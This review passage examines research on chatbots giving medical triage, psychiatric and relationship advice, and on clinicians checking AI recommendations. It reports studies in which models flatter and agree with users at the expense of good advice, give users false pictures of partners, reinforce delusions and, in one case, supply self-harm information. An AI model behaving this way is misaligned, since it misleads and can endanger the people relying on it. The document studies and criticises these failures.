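If the threshold is the problem, an instruction might fix it. Yamin and colleagues told the models how heavily to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. One prompt, for example, gave a missed emergency a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit a cost of 1, and told the model to minimise the expected cost. They then worked out which ratio best explained each model's decisions.

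The GPT and DeepSeek models generally followed the stated priority closely when they could reason before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their decisions in the right direction but not as much as the instruction required, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely changed their decisions.

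For GPT-5-mini with reasoning, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, the instruction raised the share of emergencies recognised by roughly 50% at a cost ratio of 5 or 10, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. In the larger set of cases, the share rose by about 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

Yamin and colleagues caution that the threshold cannot explain everything ChatGPT Health got wrong. Given how many people it sent to emergency care unnecessarily, it should have caught more emergencies than it did if it had acted consistently on GPT-5-mini's probabilities. Lowering a threshold usually catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. The instruction helped a lot with no apparent increase in false alarms, which suggests that the earlier decisions were inconsistent as well as too relaxed.

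They also caution that they could not reproduce ChatGPT Health, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. GPT-5-mini's decisions resembled the published answers more closely than any other model's, but a product can behave differently from the model inside it.

Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% probability of needing emergency care will need it. If a model instead reports 10% for patients whose real chance is 20%, the rule with R = 5, which sets the threshold at 17%, would keep them at home when they should go to hospital. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could compensate by reviewing a sample of its own cases to find which threshold works best for that model. It would have to repeat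 this if its patients or the model changed.

This remedy suits institutions better than individuals. A hospital can decide how many times worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, test that ratio and include it in the instructions for every conversation. Someone with chest pain is unlikely to give the model such a ratio, and the study did not test whether a phrase such as "I'd rather be safe than sorry" has the same effect.

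### Which findings hold up?

Nobody has disputed that ChatGPT Health gave the answers Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded. But the 52% figure is not a reliable general rate for emergencies or for language models. It depends heavily on one asthma attack, and changing only the format can move other models from 17% to 50%.

The strongest evidence against ChatGPT Health is the asthma case with measurements. It recommended emergency care in only 3 of 16 versions and got the plain version wrong, while the six other models recommended emergency care in all 12 of their answers to the plain version. All seven received the same prompt, with the same four letters and the same ban on questions, so the format cannot easily explain the difference. This is only one case, but its measurements included low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which ChatGPT Health could have used.

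The asthma case without measurements is harder to interpret. The six models rarely recommended immediate emergency care (D) in any format, which could mean that they all miss the same danger. Three physicians had chosen D for the original study, with support from clinical guidelines, but the physician who audited the replication did not agree that it was the only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences. A doctor on the telephone would probably not have to decide from the original message alone, because she could ask whether the inhaler was still helping and how fast the patient was breathing.

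Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, let the model ask its questions, and score only the final recommendation. This would show whether the model changes its advice from "get seen today" to "go now" once the patient reports a bad reading. It would also be fairer than making the model choose a letter or give a single free-text answer, because both end the conversation before the model gets the facts it asked for.

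### Psychiatric emergencies

Doctors can often judge the urgency of a physical illness from measurements, but they rarely have a blood test for a psychiatric emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 112 new psychiatric cases, a quarter of them emergencies. The models rated 23 of 415 emergency messages (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. Because the messages came from only 28 emergency cases, the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 15.9%.

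All 23 wrong answers recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The models often recognised that the person was getting much worse, but justified waiting because the person was not suicidal or violent. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake when it reassured the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. In both cases, the models seem to have given more weight to the absence of one well-known warning sign than to other evidence of danger.

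In 763 of their 786 errors, the models recommended more urgent care than necessary. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 19.6% right. ChatGPT Health showed the opposite pattern, doing best in the middle of the scale, so a tendency to choose the middle cannot explain how all chatbots behave.

The results support the idea that models differ mainly in how urgent a case must seem before they recommend emergency care. The 15 models put the cases in a similar order of urgency, but those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Free answers did not lead to more missed emergencies in this study. The models recognised 96.2% of emergencies when Weilnhammer and colleagues asked for a one-sentence recommendation that included when to seek care, compared with 94.4% when they chose from defined levels. Asking directly about timing may have prevented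 vague or conditional answers, which are hard to score.

These figures probably overstate how well the models would do with real patients. Another language model wrote the patients' messages, which typically ran to more than 500 words and included every fact needed for the decision. Few people in a crisis would write so much or so clearly. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own health chatbot, although the test did not include it.

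Recognising a crisis and showing someone where to get help can also be separate functions of a product. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, in which the patient had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 messages without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, even though normal blood tests do not make a suicidal person safer.

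The researchers also reported that the banner appeared more reliably when the patient had not thought of a method, but their counts support this only weakly. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 messages that mentioned a method (17%) and 25 of 128 that did not (20%). It appeared rarely and inconsistently in both groups, which is better evidence of a fault than the small difference between them.

### Breathing problems and blood in the urine

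Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, avoided several problems with the earlier format. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots through their public websites. The chatbots gave free-text answers, which respiratory physicians rated without knowing which chatbot had written them. The study's scale also had a separate level for seeing a doctor the same day.

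Fifty of the questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. A further 8%, 12% and 16% of their answers, respectively, were neither acceptable nor under-triaged. Emergencies are already at the highest triage level and can't be over-triaged, so these answers presumably did not state clearly when or where to seek care. Such an answer could leave a frightened patient as uncertain as before.

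Xiao and colleagues asked every question again about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent advice for 94.0% of the questions, Gemini for 89.3% and Grok for 84.7%. For the rest, a person could have received meaningfully different advice depending on when they asked. The researchers could not tell whether the differences came from chance or from changes the companies had made in the meantime. They also did not answer any questions the chatbots asked, so their results describe only the start of a conversation.

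The products people use can also differ widely on the same cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test. All of its errors were on messages without measurements.

There is much less evidence about urological emergencies. The original 60 vignettes included two scenarios about blood in the urine, but neither was an emergency. One involved a harmless effect of exercise, and ChatGPT Health overrated its urgency in 19 of 32 answers. Such answers could cause unnecessary worry, but they do not show whether a chatbot would recognise a urological problem that needs treatment within hours.

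### Does the model know when it is wrong?

Users could protect themselves from bad advice if models expressed less confidence when wrong. In the psychiatric test, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer. The models chose "high" for 95.6% of the answers, including all 23 in which they rated an emergency as less urgent than it was.

ChatGPT Health gave its confidence as a percentage, which varied more but was hardly more useful. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for incorrect ones. Even this small difference seems to exist because some cases were easier than others. Among versions of the same case, answers given with higher confidence were not reliably better.

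Yamin and colleagues got more useful numbers by asking instead how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care. Most models' answers ranked the patients well by risk, even when the percentages were inaccurate. A patient who asks "How sure are you?" will probably hear that the chatbot is confident. Asking "How likely is it that I need emergency care?" may reveal that the chatbot advised waiting despite an estimated risk of 20%, and the patient can then decide whether to accept that risk.

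## What goes wrong with advice on relationships and mental health?

Researchers could mark triage answers right or wrong because physicians had agreed on how urgent each case was. No panel can set the correct answer to questions such as whether to forgive a sister or leave a husband. The right choice depends a lot on what the other person is like, and a chatbot has only the user's description of them.

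Human advisers also often hear only one side of a conflict, but a friend usually knows the other person or at least remembers earlier quarrels. A counsellor can notice that a client's voice drops when her phone buzzes, and will see her again next week. A typed message leaves out tone and fear unless the user describes them, and it tends to omit circumstances she takes for granted, such as living with her husband's parents or belonging to a church that forbids divorce. The chatbot also will not check on her the next day if the talk she has planned goes badly.

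### Should she confront him?

Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend is controlling. He comments on her clothes and sulks when she sees her friends, and she asks whether she should confront him. The usual advice is to choose a calm moment, explain how his behaviour affects her, say what has to change, and be ready to leave if it doesn't. This is reasonable advice for many couples.

Suppose a woman asks a language model for advice about her relationship but doesn't mention that her partner hurt her the last time she talked about leaving. Given that history, following the usual advice could put her in hospital. She may have left it out because she is ashamed, or because she thinks of it as one bad night unrelated to her question.

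*A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with ten public-health professionals and ten members of the public. Seven of the 20 discussed violence between partners, which they had worked on or lived through. The researchers showed them a language model's answer to a question adapted from Reddit, about whether a toxic partner can be nice for a long time. The model answered that toxic relationships can change if both partners are equally committed, and recommended open communication and honesty. Participants reacted strongly to this answer. Some people write "toxic" when they mean "abusive", and the model had treated a possible case of abuse as an ordinary relationship problem without asking a follow-up question.

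The participants also described facts that change what a survivor can safely do. A user could easily leave any of them out:

| Unmentioned fact | Why ordinary advice may fail |
|---|---|
| Her partner checks her phone | The conversation itself could alert him. One social worker first asks clients in person which technology is safe to use. |
| She has several children, or an older one | Shelters limit how long people can stay, and some refuse children over a certain age. |
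| Her religious community thinks women should tolerate abuse | Blunt advice to divorce may turn her away from help altogether. |
| She has good reason to fear the police | Calling them could end with her or her partner injured or killed. |
| She is not ready to act | A list of numbers may go unused. One patient told a social worker that "the phone just felt so heavy". |

Specialised services plan for some of these risks. One participant had helped build an app for survivors with a button that instantly switches the screen to something harmless, such as the weather. Participants also wanted chatbots to send people in crisis to a national helpline, but doubted that a chatbot would recognise when to do so.

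These were small groups predicting what might go wrong, and the models they saw are now old. People with lived experience were more positive about chatbots than the professionals were. They valued free information that they could get without facing another person. But one survivor had known she needed to leave and had not wanted to. She said that the less she sought out other people, the easier it became to stay, and she thought a chatbot might make someone feel heard without helping them leave.

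Assuming the worst can also do harm. If the boyfriend is merely tactless, an adviser who calls him an abuser may end a relationship that a conversation could have mended. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake in real use. The researchers had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, to find those that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs or by taking over their moral judgements and personal decisions. In some of the most serious cases, Claude labelled users' partners "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the users to leave. Conversations that risked giving users a false picture of reality were most often about what another person thought or felt.

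The chatbot should ask the woman whether her boyfriend has ever hurt or threatened her, and whether he could see the conversation, before it judges him. If she doesn't answer, it can still explain that confronting a violent partner is dangerous and give her a helpline in her country.

### Why models agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. One cause is a common method of training. People compare two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

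P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Developers then adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding. Answer A tells him he was protecting his peace, and answer B asks how his brother took it. If 60% of raters choose A, its score will be about 0.4 higher than B's, and training will push the model towards A. The raters choose after a minute's reading, without knowing whether the brothers are still speaking a year later.

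Approval does not explain everything, though. Sharma and colleagues invented 360 messages that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that scored highest on a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. These answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, so the preference model did not push Claude towards such answers or reliably push it away from them. Companies now train models on written principles as well as on people's choices, which gives them a way to discourage flattery that raters enjoy.

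### Does agreement make people less willing to apologise?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on people in a conflict with someone else, one using a hypothetical chat and the other a live chat with a chatbot. Participants who got a sycophantic response were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who got a non-sycophantic one. Their willingness was 28% lower in the hypothetical chat (1.34 points on the rating scale) and 10% lower in the live one (0.49 points), which is the better guide to ordinary use.

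The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view, which may explain the replies' effect. Participants still trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

A later experiment complicates this result. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing the other side. Both findings could be true, since someone can accept as much blame as before and still feel less need to apologise. The difference would probably also be bigger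 if the sycophantic chatbot were compared with one that urges people to think about the other person, rather than a neutral one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 American adults over time, assigning them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, the chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could be harmful.

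By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The sycophantic chatbot had no measurable effect on how much time people spent with others or how open they were to being wrong.

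A single conversation had a similar effect. Among 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. The second effect is worrying for the boyfriend question, because a friend who has met him might have warned the person asking.

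All of these experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues used one 2024 version of GPT-4o, instructed either to agree or not to agree. They show how a chatbot's agreement affects people, but not how often current chatbots agree. Letting people choose a chatbot's personality would not solve the problem either. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

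### Treating a chatbot as an oracle

A user can hand a decision over to a chatbot even when it doesn't flatter them. Cheng and colleagues call this using a model as an oracle. A user who asks "Does this text mean that she is upset?" is requesting a verdict, while one who asks "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" still makes the judgement themselves. The researchers make the same distinction for judging behaviour, choosing what to do and writing messages.

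In two public collections of real conversations, users asked for a verdict in more than 90% of the personal questions about understanding people or judging behaviour. Questions about choosing or writing something were more evenly split. Of the 52 volunteers who donated their chat histories, only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. After seeing the figures, 23 said they used AI more than they would like and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

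Cheng and colleagues asked 520 people to discuss a decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI system. Others believed they were talking to another participant, but were actually talking to a language model playing a person. Requests for a verdict made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. People apparently expect a machine to give answers that they would not demand from a stranger. However, the model may have written differently when playing a person, which could account for part of the gap.

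Cheng and colleagues also reanalysed 95,405 messages from the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues. Requests for a verdict made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% of those to the challenging chatbot, which argued with its users, and 4.4% of those to the neutral one. People seem more likely to ask for a chatbot's opinion when it takes sides, whether it agrees or argues with them. Making chatbots more argumentative would therefore be a poor remedy for this kind of dependence, even if it reduced flattery.

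### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues, whose study Cheng and colleagues cite, analyzed conversations with Claude and how users rated them. Severe risks of disempowerment were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

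The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average.

Users gave fewer thumbs up than average when there were signs that harm had already happened. Some, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. But approval stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, since someone who still believes a false story about a partner has no reason to mark the advice down.

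These figures have several limitations. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, and the data cover only its product, Claude. Another version of Claude classified the conversations. More than 95% of its labels came within one step of a human's, but the scale had only four steps, so a "moderate" case could easily have been a mild one. Users also chose which conversations to rate. The analysis is good evidence that such conversations happen and that many users like them, but weaker evidence of exactly how often.

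### Can a chatbot act as a therapist?

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) report in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* that only 48% of people in the United States who need mental health care receive it. They gave language models instructions based on clinical guidelines, then tested whether the models could fill the gap.

The first test measured stigma. The models read short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, then answered questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. Every model answered that it would be unwilling to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family. The questions come from a survey of the American public, and some, like the one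 about marriage, don't apply to a model. The answers suggest that the models have absorbed common prejudices, but they do not show that a model would treat a client badly.

The second test is closer to therapy. The researchers wrote ten messages that a client might send, two for each of five symptoms, and judged whether each reply was appropriate. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, and five commercial therapy chatbots did so about half the time. Sixteen human therapists did so 93% of the time.

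Language models responded appropriately to signs of suicidal thoughts only about 80% of the time. In one case, a client mentioned a painful loss and then asked for information that could be used for self-harm. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and suggested professional help, but still supplied the information. A therapist would have seen that, after such a loss, the request was a possible sign of suicidal thoughts.

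The models did worst with delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model replied appropriately about 45% of the time. One message came from a client who believed he was dead. A model passed only if it told him he was probably alive. None did, although all of them invited him to say more. That rule may be too strict, because *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises clinical guidance that therapists should avoid both bluntly contradicting a delusion and going along with it. Inviting the client to say more could therefore be a sensible start. But some replies plainly went along with the delusion. Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, wrote about the client's difficult feelings "after passing away".

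Newer tests look at whole conversations, because a delusion often grows over many messages. *Lost in Delusion* compares 4,200 simulated conversations with delusional and non-delusional users. The models detected distress equally well in both, but differed in whether they acted on it. Proprietary models were more reliable than open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The paper's explanation is that a model can respond well but doesn't treat a delusion as a reason to do so. People who run an open-weight model themselves may also have no company watching for trouble.

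In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), human graders commented on conversations with two generations of ChatGPT. One found that GPT-4o reinforced and escalated the user's delusion without any safeguards. Another said GPT-5 calmed the user down, but a third noticed it redirecting the user and reinforcing the delusion in the same sentence. These are individual remarks, so they provide little evidence of how often either model fails.

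Simulated users may not respond to advice as real people would. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, one for each day of a worsening illness. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation rather than answer the last message. A fixed script makes it easy to compare models, but the imaginary patient gets worse whatever the replies are, so the test cannot show whether a good reply on the fifth day would have led a real person to see a doctor.

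There is also evidence of benefit. Moore and colleagues describe the only randomised trial of a language-model therapist they knew of. In it, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on curated mental health dialogues. Over four weeks, people who used it improved more than people on a waiting list, across a few common conditions. But the researchers excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. They also used a second model to detect crises, and clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent so they could correct mistakes.

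The trial therefore supports using a specialised chatbot for people with milder problems when clinicians are close by. Its comparison with a waiting list was also an easy one, since almost any regular attention may help more than none. The trial provides little evidence about general chatbots used alone, and none about patients with delusions, the group with whom the models did worst.

Many users are nonetheless satisfied. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults who used language models and had a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had used a model for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful. Nine percent had received replies that were, for example, dismissive, incorrect or offensive.

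### Better than the agony aunt?

Howe and colleagues had people compare ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall, but still preferred to consult a human about their own problems, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026).

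The ratings deserve some weight, because a clear, kind and thorough answer is valuable and many people have no wise friend to ask. Columnists also write for an audience, and a sharp or funny answer that entertains readers may seem less caring than a balanced one.

But the participants, like ChatGPT, saw only the letter. If the woman with the controlling boyfriend had written to a newspaper and left out the violence, readers could have given high marks to an answer that put her in danger. Raters in such a study can credit an adviser for using the facts in a letter, but not for suspecting that one is missing. Bertina and Shakeri mention research that treats algorithmic advice as a credence good, something whose quality the buyer cannot easily judge. People then judge it by signs such as fluent writing and a confident tone, which language models produce easily.

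People may prefer a human adviser partly out of habit or prejudice, but they may also value things the ratings don't measure. A human adviser can remember the problem, ask about it later and feel bad if the advice was wrong. Bertina and Shakeri argue that a chatbot can make people feel understood even though nobody is accountable for its advice.

The advice people prefer also depends on how researchers ask them about it. Cheng and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of answers to personal questions. One answer in each pair gave a verdict, and the other left more of the thinking to the user. Most people preferred the verdict, but when asked which answer would better help them develop their own interpretation, they preferred the other one.

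None of this shows whether the advice worked. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues whose title gives its main result: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. To judge advice about a quarrel, researchers would have to follow up some weeks later with the people who asked for it, and ideally speak to the other person in the quarrel too.

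## Does an expert who checks the advice restore the missing context?

Hospitals and companies often respond to worries about bad advice by promising a "human in the loop", a qualified person who reviews each recommendation before anyone acts on it. A doctor ought to do better than the lay users in the Oxford trial, who could rarely tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. But the review only works if the expert knows things about the case that the model doesn't, notices when the advice is wrong, and still has time to change the plan.

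### A trial in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, treat most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic medical record. When an officer finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can ignore the advice.

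In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and research assistants telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool decided which cases were treatment failures.

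Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1 (no difference), the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results can favor opposite conclusions because the patients seen with and without the tool were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to do badly whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The table combines the real patient numbers from these two clinics with invented failure counts.

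| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 24 of 401 (6.0%) | 49 of 1,088 (4.5%) |
| Pipeline | 12 of 585 (2.1%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Both clinics | 36 of 986 (3.7%) | 50 of 1,178 (4.2%) |

In this example, the tool does better at each clinic but worse overall. The adjusted analysis gives more weight to comparisons within clinics. In the actual trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, although each was very uncertain. The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, but it is fragile because it depends on 196 failures and the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI Consult group, compared with 29 in the other.

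### What can a null result show?

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large benefit or a large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit remains possible.

The trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm from AI Consult. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. But when researchers see no harm in n patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is roughly 1 in 1,600 for the trial's 4,693 patients. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean some 250 harmed patients a year.

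An earlier study of nearly the same tool reported much more favourable results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics after the company had randomly given about half of its officers access to the tool, AI Consult. Physicians read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had access. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

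The two results can be reconciled. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. If that was a 13% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial. Most of these errors, which included leaving out advice for the patient, evidently caused no visible harm within two weeks, so preventing some of them could hardly lower the failure rate.

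The physicians also judged only the notes. Two physicians who read the same notes agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. In the later trial, officers with AI Consult again wrote better notes, but they could copy its suggestions into the record, which can improve a note without changing what happens to the patient. When Penda telephoned patients in the earlier study, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

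### Ignoring good advice

Overreliance means following advice more than its accuracy warrants. False alarms often cause the opposite mistake, called disuse, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Disuse seems to have been the larger problem at Penda.

In the randomised trial, a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Some officers may have had good reasons they did not record, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Even so, the panel's ratings give little support to the idea that an expert reliably accepts good advice and rejects bad advice.

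The earlier study showed that officers could learn to pay attention to the alerts. In its first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its officers and showed each how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The later trial added no such incentives, which may be another reason it found less benefit.

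### Following bad advice

Researchers can measure overreliance by giving doctors wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

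Doctors given the sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The flawed set had errors in only half of the cases, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician. Every doctor had access to some version of the recommendations, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice left them worse off than no advice.

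*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was fictitious and did not involve a language model, but the study shows that people can overlook an error even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

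Other specialists have resisted errors much better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a tool for reading lung tissue gave pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and they adopted the error with harmful results in 12 of those. Results were less encouraging in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested a different pathology task. In 560 assessments, experts changed 38 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's estimate, and only 29 wrong answers to right ones.

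This has affected real patients too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, or heart tracings, that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Inaccurate advice from people can also mislead doctors. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI.

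Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, reviewed what affects people's reliance on language models. They single out trust, the user's understanding of how the model works, and how the user processes information, and they also discuss task difficulty and accountability for the decision. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. This is a problem for expert review, because the clinics with the most to gain from a model are those with few specialists to check its advice.

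### Do explanations and citations help?

Seeing a model's reasons may not be enough for a doctor to catch its mistakes. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that is convincing but slow to verify may only make people more willing to accept the answer.

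In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested cited advice from a language-model system called CORA with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and then gave a final answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

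Physicians were best at resisting CORA's mistakes when they thought none of its sources supported the wrong answer. Among physicians who had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 such decisions, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported CORA. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the results suggest that a citation that looks relevant can make a physician less likely to catch the error.

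### Is a doctor with a model better than the model alone?

CORA's users did better than they had done alone, but probably worse than CORA. Let a be the number of cases that only the model gets right at first, and b the number that only the doctor gets right. Let R be the share of a in which the doctor switches to the model's answer, and S the share of b in which the doctor keeps their own. Leaving aside cases where both start out right or both start out wrong, the pair beats the model alone only if

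b × S > a × (1 − R).

In the dermatology study, the physicians avoided 31 of CORA's mistakes (b = 48, S = 64.6%) but turned down 61 of its correct answers (a = 171, R = 64.3%). The published counts imply that CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians using it.

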